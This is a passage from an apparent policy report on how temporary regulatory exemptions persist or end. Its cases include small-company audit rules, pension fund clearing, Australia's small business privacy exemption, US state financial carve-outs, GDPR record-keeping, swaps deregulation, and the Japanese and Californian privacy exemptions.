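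The 2020 exemption looks more harmless. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2019, since updated) compared companies just below the $100 million revenue limit with those just above it and found no decline in controls or in the accuracy of accounts. Many of the newly exempt companies had been audited before, so their controls may have stayed in place after the audits stopped. If so, the studies don't contradict each other, and a longer follow-up might find a decline.

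McCallen and colleagues also found that newly exempt companies rarely kept the audit voluntarily, so their past spending on compliance did not make them want to keep the duty. Most of the cost of an audit recurs every year, and a company saves that money as soon as the duty ends, however much it has already spent. Fornelli's hope in 2010 that compliance would settle the argument may have been too optimistic even if the timing had worked.

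### Pension funds and cash collateral

A pension fund has to pay its members for decades, and when interest rates fall, it needs more money today to cover those payments. Many funds protect themselves with interest rate swaps, contracts with a bank that gain value when rates fall and lose value when they rise.

In 2009, after the financial crisis, the G20 governments agreed that standard contracts of this kind should go through clearing houses, also called central counterparties. A clearing house stands between the two sides, so that if one fails, the other still gets paid. To protect itself, it collects initial margin, a deposit at the start, and variation margin, a payment that covers each day's change in the contract's value. Clearing houses require variation margin in cash.

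Suppose interest rates rise and a fund's swaps lose £10 million in a day (the numbers are invented). A fund that deals directly with a bank can usually hand over £10 million of the gilts (UK government bonds) it already owns. A fund that uses a clearing house must find £10 million in cash, sometimes within hours. To be ready, it might keep an extra £100 million in cash. If that money would have earned 3 percentage points more in other investments, the reserve costs the fund's members £3 million a year.

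The EU's 2012 law on derivatives exempted pension funds from clearing to allow time to find a way for them to supply the necessary cash without reducing pensions. HM Treasury's *Pension fund clearing exemption* (2025) notes that EU authorities extended the exemption several times, and that the UK kept it after leaving the EU.

The EU eventually ended the exemption, while the UK kept it. In 2019 EU legislators extended the exemption to June 2021 and allowed the European Commission to grant up to two further one-year extensions. The Commission used both. In early 2022 the EU's markets regulator advised that pension funds were largely ready, and the exemption expired on June 18, 2023. The UK extended its version by two years in April 2023 and asked for evidence on the exemption's future that November. In January 2025 the government decided to keep the exemption, and it removed the end date that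 June.

The Treasury received 26 responses about the exemption, from pension schemes, asset managers, market infrastructure firms, trade associations and consultants. Seventeen wanted it made permanent, four wanted it to continue but not necessarily permanently, two wanted it to expire, and three were neutral or gave no view. Most respondents used the exemption or advised those who did, and none represented the taxpayers who might have to pay for a financial crisis.

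Respondents described an industry that has organized itself around the exemption. Most funds that can avoid clearing do so. They usually pay no initial margin, hold little cash, and deal directly with banks that accept gilts. Few of the firms that give clients access to clearing houses serve pension schemes. Some respondents doubted that these firms could cope if every fund had to clear, and some said the firms may charge pension schemes more than other clients.

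Those shortages may be partly the result of the exemption, because a bank has little reason to build a service for customers who don't have to buy it. Some pension schemes clear some or all of their swaps by choice, to reduce their exposure to a bank failure or to avoid other collateral rules, so the obstacles can be overcome. But one of the main arguments for making the exemption permanent was the industry's lack of progress on the cash problem, which the exemption was supposed to allow time to solve.

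The Treasury found clear evidence that ending the exemption would leave funds with less to invest in productive assets. It accepted that clearing could make the financial system safer by reducing the risk from a bank's failure and pushing funds to hold more cash, but it found this benefit harder to assess. Some respondents warned that demands for cash could make a crisis worse. In March 2020, for example, when investors everywhere wanted cash, the market in which funds borrow against gilts showed signs of breaking down.

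These arguments may well be right for the UK. Respondents pointed out that US pension funds rely less on derivatives because the US has a larger and more varied corporate bond market, and they made a similar point about the EU. The UK case therefore fails part of the test for entrenchment, because a government starting afresh in 2025 might have exempted pension funds on the merits. However, its reasons would have included the lack of clearing services, which the exemption probably made worse.

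### Why nobody finished the work

All three exemptions were supposed to end when somebody completed a task, and the exempt firms had no reason to help. A mining company gained nothing by giving the EPA data that might show its waste was dangerous. A pension fund could keep using gilts whether or not anyone found a way to turn them into cash quickly. In the audit case, regulators did part of the work in 2007, when they simplified the auditing standard after complaints from larger companies, which were already paying for the audit and wanted it to be cheaper. Small companies could have used the cheaper audit too, but they had been arguing for another delay.

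This suggests that covering some firms early can produce tools that would make it cheaper to cover the rest. Lawmakers may still leave the rest exempt, as Congress did in 2010, when it chose a permanent exemption even though the audit was cheaper than in 2004.

Finishing a study wasn't enough either. The EPA completed its studies, found hazards in most of the wastes and left most of them exempt. In 2011 the SEC's staff found no good case for widening the audit exemption, and Congress widened it within a year. Part of the difficulty is that the costs of compliance are easier to measure than the benefits. Exempt firms know roughly what compliance would cost them and will tell an official who asks. The benefits are spread over investors, neighbors or taxpayers, and are often disasters that don't happen. An official who compares a clear estimate of costs with a vague estimate of benefits will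 tend to choose the exemption, as the Treasury did, even without pressure from lobbyists.

The exemptions also differed in what happened if no one acted. The waste exemption continued unless the EPA acted. The audit exemption had an end date, but the SEC could move it without asking Congress. After 2019, the EU's exemption for pension funds would end unless the European Parliament and national governments agreed on a new law, and it ended. California's exemption for employee data also had an end date in the statute and needed a new law to continue, and it expired too. Two cases are weak evidence, and EU pension funds may have been readier than British ones. But they may have been ready partly because they could see the final deadline coming.

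A firm date can arrive before anyone has solved the problem that justified the exemption. One way to reduce that risk is to renew an exemption only for firms that supply data or test a substitute. The EU's registration deadlines for existing chemicals worked in much the same way. A mining company that had to supply data by October 1983 to stay exempt would have had a strong reason to get the study finished. But legislators can always change a date they set, including the delayed start dates in the EU AI Act.

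## What happened when privacy laws left out small and already regulated firms?

Australia's Parliament extended the Privacy Act of 1988 from government agencies to private companies in general in 2000, but it exempted most businesses. The exemption took effect in 2001, and no government presented it as temporary. A law reform body recommended removing it in 2008, and the government agreed in principle in 2023, but it is still in force. Some American states narrowed an exemption for financial companies within a few years of creating it, and EU legislators have agreed to widen an exemption that had helped almost nobody.

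### The A$3 million threshold

Australia's exemption covers businesses that turned over A$3 million or less in the previous financial year. The 2008 report of the Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC), which advises the federal government, sets out the original reasons. Ministers believed that many small businesses held little personal information, and that those with customer records didn't sell or use them in ways that put privacy at much risk. They also wanted to keep compliance costs down.

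Officials chose turnover over headcount because a business with few staff can hold a lot of data, especially online. They then looked for a figure that would class about as many businesses as small as the statistics bureau's headcount definition did. They settled on A$3 million, which covered about 94 percent of Australian businesses. Those businesses made only about 30 percent of sales, so the law still applied to most commercial activity. A parliamentary committee accepted in 2000 that any figure would look arbitrary.

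Parliament attached conditions to the exemption. A small business loses it if, for example, it provides health services and holds health information, trades in personal information without consent, or works under contract for the federal government. Later changes also removed the exemption for firms that report to the government under anti-money-laundering law and, from December 2007, for firms that run or use tenant databases, which four inquiries had criticized. Inquiries had also identified small internet service providers, debt collectors and dating agencies as risky, but in 2008 these were generally still exempt.

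### The case for removal and the case against

In a 2005 review, the privacy regulator wanted to keep the exemption but define it by headcount, with a limit of 20 employees. A Senate committee that reviewed it the same year wanted to remove it. The government kept it unchanged, saying that removing it would be inconsistent with its commitment to "cutting red tape".

The ALRC concluded in 2008 that the exemption was "neither necessary nor justifiable". It argued that the risk to privacy depends on what a business does with information and how much it holds, not on its size. By then the law listed seven kinds of small business that the exemption didn't cover, and the ALRC took the length of the list as a sign that the original assumption of low risk no longer held. The exceptions also made it hard for customers and some shop owners to tell whether a particular shop had to comply.

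The ALRC also noted that the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand had no such exemption. Japan exempted firms with small databases but has since abolished that exemption. The EU restricts exports of personal data to countries whose protection it doesn't consider adequate, and in 2001 its privacy regulators listed the small business exemption among their concerns about Australia. Without a finding of adequacy, Australian firms that receive data from Europe need special contract terms.

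Business groups and the privacy regulator defended the exemption, which the regulator thought necessary to avoid needless cost. The ALRC records supporters' arguments that small firms have fewer customers and less reason to pass information on, and that their dependence on repeat business already gives them a motive to treat it carefully. Some groups predicted higher prices and more business failures if the exemption were removed. The Real Estate Institute of Australia added that small businesses attracted proportionately fewer privacy complaints than large ones.

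A low number of complaints is weak evidence of how exempt firms behave, because the regulator had no power over them and customers who know this have little reason to complain to it. Of the complaints about private companies that the regulator closed as outside its jurisdiction between December 2001 and January 2005, 20 percent concerned the small business exemption.

The evidence on cost was not much better. The regulator cited a government taskforce's finding that complying with regulation of every kind can take up to 25 percent of a large company's time, and argued that small firms would find it even harder. That figure doesn't show what privacy duties would add. The ALRC commissioned its own research and also cited Moira Paterson, a legal academic. Paterson argued that costs are likely to be significant only for firms with poor records, and that data protection measures in Quebec may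 even have saved some firms money. Paterson's New Zealand evidence included a 1994 forecast by the country's Real Estate Institute, a trade body, that a new privacy law would not impose significant costs. The ALRC's main answer was that cost alone couldn't justify the exemption.

Both sides agreed that the A$3 million threshold was arbitrary. The Real Estate Institute and the Council of Small Business wanted to raise it to A$5 million to account for inflation. A car dealers' group complained that a small dealer could turn over A$6 million or A$7 million while making very little profit. Governments have never changed the figure, and prices have roughly doubled since 2000, so inflation has narrowed the exemption.

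### Agreement in principle

In February 2023 a review by the Attorney-General's Department proposed removing the exemption, but only after the government had analyzed the effects, developed support for small businesses, worked out a way to comply that was proportionate to the risk, and waited until small businesses were able to comply. The government accepted the proposal in principle that September.

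The last condition resembles the unfinished tasks that prolonged temporary exemptions in waste law and pension regulation. A café owner has no reason to prepare for a law that may never apply, and vendors have little reason to design a cheap product for small businesses like the café. These businesses would probably be ready sooner if the government first set a date for the law to cover them, as the EU did for pension funds.

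The government has now passed up two chances to act on the exemption. A 2024 law dealt with 23 of the review's 116 proposals but left the exemption unchanged. The Australian technology industry's association complained about this in a submission, calling the exemption "anomalous when compared with other mature jurisdictions" (AIIA, 2024). Its members include companies that already have to comply and companies that sell technology to others, so they had little to lose from a wider scope.

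The government had a second chance to remove the exemption in its draft bill of August 31, 2026. The Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper, *Privacy Reform* (2026), describes a package of roughly 40 proposals, and removing the exemption isn't among them. Sparke Helmore (2026), an Australian law firm, lists removal first among the recommendations that the government had agreed to but left out of the draft. *A new era for privacy*, by Rountree, Guyot and colleagues (2026) at another firm, notes that the omission will continue to hamper any attempt to win EU recognition. Rountree and colleagues had not seen a regulatory impact assessment for the bill, so the debate over costs still lacks current official figures.

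Submissions closed on September 18. The government planned to introduce a bill before the end of the year, but the Attorney-General's Department describes the draft as "subject to further consideration by government". On November 24, the Dynamic Business article *Let's talk* still told business owners that their privacy duties depend partly on their revenue.

The draft could narrow the exemption indirectly. Crompton and Shao (2026) note that "trading" personal information was already in the Act, "buried in the small-business exemption", and that the draft turns it into a general rule. Trading would include disclosing information for direct marketing, even through advertising cookies and tracking pixels. The draft also widens the definition of personal information to cover information about people whom a firm can single out without knowing their names. A small online shop that shares its visitors'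 browsing data with an advertising network might then lose the exemption, although its turnover hadn't changed. Rountree and colleagues mention the trading rule as the only adjustment affecting the exemption.

Lawmakers starting afresh probably wouldn't exempt 94 percent of businesses, since comparable countries didn't and the government has accepted the case for removing the exemption. It is harder to tell whether having the exemption made it more difficult to remove. Small business groups were strong enough to win it in 2000, so their strength today may have nothing to do with having had it. Unlike the owners of old power plants, the exempt firms didn't make large investments that depend on it. But the exemption did leave about two million firms without practice in handling personal information while ordinary shops were moving their customer records online. That has probably made covering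 these firms a bigger change now than it would have been in 2000.

### How money-laundering rules brought in small firms

While the government was deciding what to do about the exemption, another law removed it for some firms. Since 2006 the Privacy Act has applied to small businesses that must report to the government under anti-money-laundering law. At first these were mostly financial and gambling businesses, but on July 1, 2026 Parliament's 2024 reforms extended the reporting duties to lawyers, accountants, conveyancers, real estate agents and dealers in precious metals and stones.

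These firms must now verify their clients' identities, often by checking passports or driver's licenses, and keep the records. According to Dynamic Business' *New anti-money laundering laws could get your business fined over privacy, too*, those with turnover below A$3 million can now also face fines under the Privacy Act. Michael King, a financial crime expert at Charles Sturt University, estimates that the reforms bring in about 100,000 more businesses. Even if all were small, they would equal only about one in twenty of the 1.9 million businesses that the ALRC thought were small enough to qualify for the exemption in 2007. Real estate agents are among the newly covered businesses, although their institute had campaigned to keep the exemption.

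The Privacy Act covers the information that a small firm collects for its anti-money-laundering checks, but not necessarily everything else it holds. For example, it covers an accountant's copy of a client's passport but may not cover the firm's newsletter mailing list. The privacy regulator foresaw this difficulty in 2007 and suggested that many firms would find it simpler to treat all their information as though the Act covered it.

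AUSTRAC, the financial crime regulator, published starter kits for small legal, conveyancing and accounting practices and an online checker that shows a business whether the new rules apply to it. It opened enrollment on March 31. By late September it had begun fining firms that failed to enroll. So when a law had a firm start date, a regulator produced the templates that small firms lacked. However, the kits cover money laundering, not privacy, and some firms are struggling, according to Richard Mallam, whose company sells identity checks and has helped develop a product that would let clients verify their identity once and reuse the result.

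### How much templates and advisers mattered in Australia

The clearest trace of compliance infrastructure in the Australian case is the ALRC's finding that some exempt businesses wrongly said on their websites that the Privacy Act bound them. These businesses had never opted in to the Act, and only 184 businesses in total had done so by 2008. The ALRC doesn't say why they made the claim, but a small firm that copied a larger company's privacy policy would have copied this statement too. Other exempt firms had signed contracts that required them to comply with the Act. In both cases, the regulator still had no jurisdiction, so customers or business partners with a complaint had little recourse.

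Advisers tell small firms who is exempt, but there is little sign that advisers have defended the exemption. Sprintlaw (2026), an online law firm that serves small businesses, tells readers that many of them may still be exempt but should prepare anyway as they grow. CPA Australia, which represents accountants, did oppose removing the exemption in 2007, but many accountants run small practices that would have had to comply, so this doesn't show that they were protecting advisory work. Nobody seems to have measured what tools or advice would cost an exempt Australian firm today, and that figure would best show how far missing infrastructure is to blame.

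### When a federal law covers only some of a firm's data

American states faced a different problem, since some firms already had privacy duties under federal law. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires financial institutions to protect information about people who obtain financial products for personal or family use, to explain how they share it, and to let people refuse some kinds of sharing. The term "financial institution" covers payday lenders, many tax preparers, and car dealers that arrange loans, as well as banks. The act lets states add stronger protections.

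In 2018, states began passing general privacy laws that let people see, correct and delete the data companies hold about them, and refuse its sale. To avoid overlap with the federal law, lawmakers could exempt either the information it covers (a data-level exemption) or the whole company subject to it (an entity-level exemption).

Consider a car dealership that is large enough for its state's privacy law to apply and arranges loans for some of its customers.

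| The dealership's records | Does the federal law apply? | State law with a data-level exemption | State law with an entity-level exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's loan application | Yes | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Repair history of a customer who paid cash | No | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| Browsing data from a visitor to the website who never bought a car | No | Applies | Doesn't apply |

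Under the entity-level exemption, neither law protects the last two kinds of record. A dealership that never arranges loans would have to honor a request to delete the same browsing data. Offering loans would therefore exempt a dealership from state duties over records unrelated to loans.

Supporters of entity-level exemptions say they are simple. Without them, a bank would have to sort every customer record by the law that governs it, and give different answers to requests about different parts of the same file. Federal examiners also check how banks handle data. That argument is strong for banks but much weaker for car dealers, which the same clause exempts.

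### How the clause spread, and where it has narrowed

California's 2018 law exempted data covered by the federal act. Virginia's 2021 law instead exempted any "financial institution or data subject to Title V" of that act. Connecticut enacted the same words in 2022 and Texas in 2023. Other states wrote close variants, some of which also exempt the institutions' affiliates. In November 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau counted 18 states with general privacy laws, all of which exempted either financial institutions or the data that the federal act covers.

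Waldman found evidence that privacy proposals impose similar duties, and the Virginia clause shows that legislators copy exemptions too. Copying lets companies that operate in several states rely on one analysis, and a clause that has already passed elsewhere attracts less opposition. But the state also takes on any gaps in the clause, whether or not its legislators considered the effect on car dealers.

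Oregon in 2023 and Minnesota in 2024 later chose a middle course, writing data-level exemptions and separately exempting banks and similar institutions. Montana and Connecticut, which had started with entity-level exemptions, then moved the same way. Montana's change took effect in October 2025, a year after its privacy law, and Connecticut's in July 2026, three years after its law. Both states still exempt institutions such as banks and credit unions as a whole. In either state, the car dealership would now be exempt only for its loan data.

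Connecticut's attorney general, who enforces the state's privacy law, reported that many early complaints concerned exempt companies or data and asked legislators to narrow the exemptions. The Australian regulator was turning away the same sort of complaint twenty years earlier, but it supported Australia's exemption.

These changes came too quickly for much compliance infrastructure to form around the gap. Large lenders also already had a way to sort their records, since California had required it from 2020, so they could extend an existing system when Connecticut narrowed its exemption. That may have made the change easier, but the evidence is only circumstantial. Lobbying and supervision explain who kept the exemption at least as well as compliance infrastructure does. Banks are well organized and closely examined, while payday lenders and car dealers have no comparable supervisors to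 cite.

### The European record-keeping exemption

The GDPR requires organizations to keep a written record of how they use personal data, including what they collect, why, and whom they share it with. It exempts organizations with fewer than 250 employees, except for processing that is likely to put people's rights at risk, is more than occasional, or involves sensitive data such as health records.

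The exemption covered very little because it was limited to "occasional" processing. A bakery with six employees pays them every month, so its payroll isn't occasional and needs a record. In 2018 Europe's data protection authorities confirmed that any one of the three conditions restores the duty, though only for the processing concerned. National regulators then published templates, such as the French authority's simple spreadsheet for small businesses. In this case the tools helped small firms comply with a duty from which the law had seemed to exempt them.

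In May 2025 the European Commission proposed a larger exemption as part of a package called Omnibus IV. According to its reasoning, reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU legislation, a firm that grows past 250 employees loses all the relief reserved for smaller companies at once, a "cliff-edge" that can discourage growth. The Commission therefore defined a new category, the small mid-cap, with fewer than 750 employees and limits on turnover or assets. Nearly 38,000 companies would qualify. The authorities supported the general aim but asked the Commission to explain why it had chosen 750.

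The European Parliament's economic committee went further, seeking a threshold of 1,000 employees and a review of the thresholds every five years, according to JD Supra's *ECON Adopts Report On Mitigating Measures For Small Mid-Cap Enterprises*. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a provisional deal in June 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EP reaches provisional agreement on simplified rules for small "mid-cap" companies* (2026). National representatives confirmed the text on June 26, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026). On November 26, Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD* (2026) reported that Parliament had adopted the measure, which frees certain firms with fewer than 1,000 employees from keeping a full record but keeps duties for high-risk activities. The Council's formal adoption is usually the last step before such a law is published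 and takes effect.

For most firms, the change to the exemption's conditions matters more than the higher headcount limit. The bakery was always far below 250 employees, so raising the limit to 1,000 does nothing for it. It benefits because the Commission's proposal dropped the test of whether processing is occasional and kept the duty only where processing is likely to pose a high risk. The higher limit matters to a company with 600 employees, which has had to keep a full record since 2018. The proposal still has a sharp cutoff, but at a higher headcount.

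This case tests the idea that a duty is harder to remove once companies have paid for the infrastructure to comply with it. Companies with 250 to 999 employees have had more than eight years to build their records, often with software bought to do so, and the software vendors stood to lose customers. Legislators still removed the duty for these companies, including larger ones than the Commission had suggested exempting. One reason may be that keeping records, like being audited, costs money every year.

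Some companies may keep their records anyway. The records show what data a firm holds, which it has to know to answer a customer's request for a copy, report a breach, or decide whether any of its processing is high-risk. Large customers may also keep asking for records in their contracts. Records cost far less than the audits that newly exempt American companies gave up, and they help with more of a firm's other duties.

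## When have carve-outs been removed?

Legislators do end exemptions, sometimes after decades. In 2016 Congress ordered the EPA to evaluate chemicals it had mostly left alone for forty years, and in 2023 the EU made pension funds start using clearing houses. Three other exemptions ended for different reasons. Congress ended the exemption for swaps after the 2008 financial crisis. Japan's parliament ended one for firms with little data as part of a wider reform of privacy law. California's exemptions for data on employees and business contacts expired because legislators failed to renew them.

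### Swaps and the 2008 crisis

US law required people to use a regulated exchange to trade futures, which are contracts that fix today the price of a later sale. In the 1980s banks began selling swaps directly to customers, or "over the counter", and lawyers disagreed about whether swaps were futures. If they were, swaps sold this way were illegal, and a customer who lost money on one might persuade a court to cancel it.

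In 1992 Congress let the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the futures regulator, exempt swaps, and the agency did so in January 1993. The exemption covered only banks, companies and other large parties. An exempt swap could not have standardized economic terms or trade on anything like an exchange, and each party's creditworthiness had to matter to the deal. The idea was that parties who negotiated their own contracts could protect themselves. The CFTC kept its powers against fraud and price manipulation.

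The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body, counted about $5 trillion of interest rate and currency swaps at the end of 1992. That is the notional amount, which is much larger than the money at stake. Suppose a company with a $100 million loan agrees to pay a bank a fixed 5 percent on that amount in exchange for a floating rate. If the floating rate averages 4 percent over the year, the company pays the bank a net $1 million. The swap still counts as $100 million in the statistics, although that sum never changes hands.

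In May 1998 the CFTC's chair, Brooksley Born, published a paper asking whether the exemption still suited the market. The heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC announced the same day that they had "grave concerns". They feared that the paper would cast doubt on whether existing contracts were enforceable. Congress stopped the CFTC from writing new swap rules for several months. In December 2000 the Commodity Futures Modernization Act exempted most swaps between large parties from regulation.

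Contracts signed because of the exemption had become a reason not to question it. The exemption also meets the test for entrenchment that Levinson and Sachs suggest, since it became harder to change than it had been to create. The CFTC had created it alone, but after 2000 only Congress could end it. The officials also had reasons on the merits. In a 1999 report, the CFTC (by then under a new chair) and the other three agencies argued that professional parties didn't need the protections that the law gives small investors.

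The Bank for International Settlements, which collects statistics from central banks, put the notional amount of over-the-counter derivatives worldwide at $95 trillion at the end of 2000 and $673 trillion in June 2008. Replacing all the June 2008 contracts at that month's market prices would have cost about $20 trillion.

By then most of the market used ISDA's Master Agreement, a standard contract first published in 1987. Two firms sign it once and negotiate a schedule of changes, and after that each new trade needs only a short confirmation. If one firm fails, the other can cancel all their trades and settle them with a single net payment. ISDA also commissioned legal opinions on whether courts in dozens of countries would uphold this netting.

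The Master Agreement let each pair of firms decide how much collateral to exchange. AIG, an insurer with a very high credit rating, had promised to cover losses on more than $400 billion of other people's debt, and generally had to post collateral only if its rating or the value of the debt fell. In 2008 both fell, and that September the government lent AIG $85 billion. The government's total commitment eventually reached about $182 billion, though losses in AIG's securities lending business also contributed to the need for the rescue.

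The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 repealed the main exclusions of 2000. Dealers had to register, report their swaps to databases and collect collateral on swaps that didn't go through a clearing house. The CFTC could require firms to clear standard swaps, and from March 2013 it did so for common interest rate and credit swaps. Congress exempted swaps signed before the clearing duty began, as long as someone reported them. That answered much of the 1998 objection, because existing contracts remained valid until they expired.

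Several exemptions survived or appeared in the new rules:

- Companies outside finance can skip clearing when they use a swap to reduce a commercial risk, as an airline does when it fixes its fuel price. In 2015 Congress also freed them from the collateral rules for uncleared swaps.
- The CFTC exempted banks with assets of $10 billion or less from clearing when they hedge their own risks.
- The Treasury exempted foreign exchange swaps and forwards from clearing in 2012, though firms still have to report them.
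- A firm has to register as a dealer only if it deals in more than $8 billion of swaps a year. The CFTC had planned for that threshold to fall to $3 billion at the end of 2017, but it postponed the change twice and made $8 billion permanent in 2018.

With the last of these, as with the audit exemption for small companies, a transitional threshold became the final one. Congress removed the broad exemption in one vote, and the agency then let a narrower one become permanent with far less public attention.

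### How ISDA adapted its contracts

The new rules required changes to a huge number of existing agreements. If 1,000 firms each trade with 20 others, amending the agreement between each pair separately would take 10,000 negotiations. ISDA instead used a protocol, in which a firm signs a letter accepting a standard set of amendments, and its agreements with every other firm that has signed change accordingly. The 1,000 firms then need only 1,000 letters.

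ISDA published Dodd-Frank protocols in August 2012 and March 2013. The paperwork still took longer than regulators expected, and the CFTC moved some deadlines from the start of 2013 to May and July. The SEC postponed small companies' audits for much longer, by roughly five years.

Some of the tools for clearing also existed before the law. A London clearing house had handled interest rate swaps between banks since 1999. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the clearing house closed out Lehman's $9 trillion of swaps without loss to its other members. In 2009 dealers, under pressure from regulators, used an ISDA protocol to standardize credit default swaps, which made the swaps easier to clear.

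So the standard contracts that grew up around the exemption later made it easier to remove. ISDA still didn't support the new rules, and it joined lawsuits against the CFTC's limits on the size of trading positions and against the agency applying its rules abroad. ISDA's most powerful members were the dealers, who earned more when customers couldn't easily compare prices, and this explains its opposition better than any attachment to its own documents.

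### Japan's 5,000-person exemption

Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information took full effect in April 2005. According to Kirchhoff and Schiebe's *The Reform of the Japanese Act on Protection of Personal Information*, it exempted any business whose database had never held data on more than 5,000 identifiable people in the past six months. A shop with 6,000 people in its loyalty program had to comply, while a firm with sensitive records on 4,000 people did not. Unlike Australia's turnover threshold, this test at least measured how much data a business held.

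A government advisory council judged the threshold appropriate in 2007. The Consumer Commission's 2011 expert panel report, *個人情報保護専門調査会報告書*, recorded more doubt. Some participants wanted to lower the threshold in steps, and one complained that consumers couldn't tell which businesses the Act covered. The panel listed the question for further study without recommending an answer.

In June 2014 the government decided to abolish the exemption. Its policy outline, which appears in the Cabinet Secretariat's *パーソナルデータの利活用に関する制度改正の状況* (2014), also proposed that firms posing little risk would not face official recommendations or orders unless they had broken the rules deliberately or through gross negligence. The Cabinet Secretariat's summary of the bill (2015) does not mention this concession. The Diet passed the bill in September 2015, and businesses with databases of any size had to comply from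 May 30, 2017.

The official reason, in the same summary, was that a firm holding data on 5,000 people or fewer can still harm people's rights. That was also true in 2003, so it doesn't explain why the government acted in 2014.

### Did the EU cause the change?

Kirchhoff and Schiebe write that Japan reformed the law partly so that foreign markets such as the EU would recognize it as a safe place for data. Good evidence supports this as a motive for the reform as a whole. In its 2014 slides, the government noted that Europe considered Japan's protection insufficient, and that Japanese companies had to go to great trouble individually to get approval to bring personal data home from Europe. One comment in the 2011 report suggested studying why the EU had objected to Australia's law, which included a small business exemption.

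The evidence that the EU's view caused Japan to end the 5,000-person exemption is much weaker. The doubts about Japan in the 2011 report concern its lack of an independent regulator and its weak remedies. The 2015 summary lists the end of the exemption among miscellaneous amendments, separately from the cross-border changes. Kirchhoff and Schiebe attribute the new category of sensitive information to European influence but don't say the same of the exemption's removal. The EU recognized Japan's law as adequate in January 2019, and the exemption might well have been an obstacle had it survived. Recognition is therefore a plausible reason for ending the exemption, but the official documents don't give it as one.

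A large data leak is an even less likely cause. The government's summary cites a leak at an education company as background to the bill. But that company, Benesse, disclosed the leak in July 2014, after the government had decided to abolish the exemption. Benesse also held far more than 5,000 records, so the Act already covered it.

My Number, Japan's system of personal identification numbers, probably mattered more. The law creating it passed in 2013, and employers have had to collect their workers' numbers for tax and social security since 2016. According to Atsumi & Sakai's *Major Revisions to Japan's Personal Information Protection Regime* (2017), its strict data rules apply to everyone who holds the numbers. A firm with three employees therefore had data protection duties before the general exemption ended. Anti-money-laundering law later had a similar effect on small firms in Australia.

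The number system also gave Japan a general privacy regulator. Until then, ministers had each enforced the Act in their own sectors. Jones Day's *Framework for Amendment to Japan's Personal Information Protection Act* (2014) counts 40 sets of guidelines for 27 sectors, and reports that ministers issued no orders and only seven recommendations from 2005 to 2012. In 2014 the government set up a commission to supervise the use of the numbers. Shimpo (2016), in *改正個人情報保護法の論点*, explains that the Diet amended the two laws together partly to turn this commission into a general privacy regulator, which opened in January 2016. The Diet had already voted to end the exemption by then, so the new regulator helped by making the wider law workable.

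Weak enforcement may also explain why exempt firms don't seem to have fought harder to keep their exemptions, since being exempt from duties that hardly anyone enforced wasn't worth much to them.

### What help small firms received

The new regulator published general guidelines in four volumes in November 2016, six months before the change. In *改正個人情報保護法への実務対応*, a talk to small businesses, the lawyer Fukumoto (2016) describes the main volume as absorbing the economy ministry's older guidelines, which firms had treated as the standard. Small firms could therefore use advice that officials had developed over a decade for larger ones.

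The guidelines also suggested simpler security measures for firms with up to 100 employees. Atsumi & Sakai's examples include writing basic rules for handling data, naming someone to check that staff follow them, and keeping operating systems up to date. Firms don't qualify if they process data for others or have held data on more than 5,000 people in the past six months. So the old 5,000-person threshold remains, but it now determines how much security a firm needs instead of whether the law applies to it.

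Fukumoto spoke at a seminar that the Japan Chamber of Commerce and Industry held with JIPDEC, which runs a privacy certification scheme. He thought small firms were paying less attention to the change than they had to the identification numbers, although it would affect them more. The law firm Morgan Lewis found that awareness was also relatively low in the small Japanese offices of foreign-owned financial firms. Larger companies were more concerned about the burden of the new rules. Keidanren's *Situation Ahead of Enforcement of Amended Act* (2016) lists the business federation's requests, including enough time to prepare and security rules that would not create excessive paperwork.

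### California's expiring exemptions

California's 2018 privacy law defined a consumer as any California resident, which included a company's own workers and the people it dealt with at other companies. Employers objected that the law was meant for shoppers. In 2019, before it took effect, the legislature exempted most data about employees, job applicants and contractors, and most data that companies exchange when they deal with one another. Unions opposed a permanent exemption for employee data, and both exemptions were set to expire on January 1, 2021.

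The exemptions were partial. Employers still had to tell workers what data they collected, and workers could sue over some data breaches. But workers couldn't demand to see, correct or delete their files.

In November 2020 voters approved Proposition 24 with about 56 percent of the vote. The measure strengthened the law and extended both exemptions, but only to January 1, 2023. The legislature had already passed a backup extension to 2022 that would apply only if the measure failed.

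California's legislature can't amend a law voters passed unless the law allows it. Proposition 24 allows amendments by a simple majority of each house if they are "consistent with and further the purpose and intent" of the measure. Its statement of purpose includes protecting the privacy of employees and extending the exemptions until January 1, 2023. A bill to extend them further would therefore have invited a lawsuit claiming it contradicted what voters had approved.

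The limit wasn't absolute, and supporters of an extension had an argument because the statement of purpose also recognizes that an employer's relationship with its workers differs from a shop's with its customers. In February 2022, Assembly member Evan Low introduced one bill to make the exemptions permanent and another to extend them to 2026. That August, Assembly member Ken Cooley tried to add an extension to 2025 to a different bill. Employers' groups wanted more time, while unions wanted protection from workplace monitoring, and the legislature finished its session on August 31 without passing any of these proposals.

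By the time California's exemption for employee data expired, four other states had passed general privacy laws, and all four exempted employee data with no end date. This suggests the exemption had plenty of political support and that legislators starting afresh might have enacted it. It ended in California because its supporters needed a new law to extend it and couldn't get one passed.

Covered companies had been answering customers' requests since 2020, so they already had forms, software and trained staff. These helped only partly with employees' requests. A customer's record may be a list of purchases, but an employee's file can include emails about a complaint or notes from an investigation, which also contain information about other people. Enforcement followed quickly, with the attorney general sending inquiries to large employers in July 2023. In 2025 the state's privacy agency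 fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million in a case that included its failure to notify job applicants of their rights.

### What the three removals have in common

| | Swaps | Japan | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in force | 1993 to 2010, with clearing from 2013 | 2005 to 2017 | 2020 to 2022 |
| Who had to act for it to continue | Nobody | Nobody | The legislature, within limits that voters had set |
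| Investment that relied on it | Very large: trading businesses and trillions of dollars in contracts | Small: exempt firms had mostly avoided spending | Small: employers had put off work on their staff records |
| Tools for complying | Clearing houses and standard contracts | Official guidelines for larger firms, and rules for identification numbers | Systems for answering customers' requests |
| What remained | Exemptions for commercial users, small banks, small dealers and some currency contracts | Simpler security measures for small firms | No general exemption for either kind of data |

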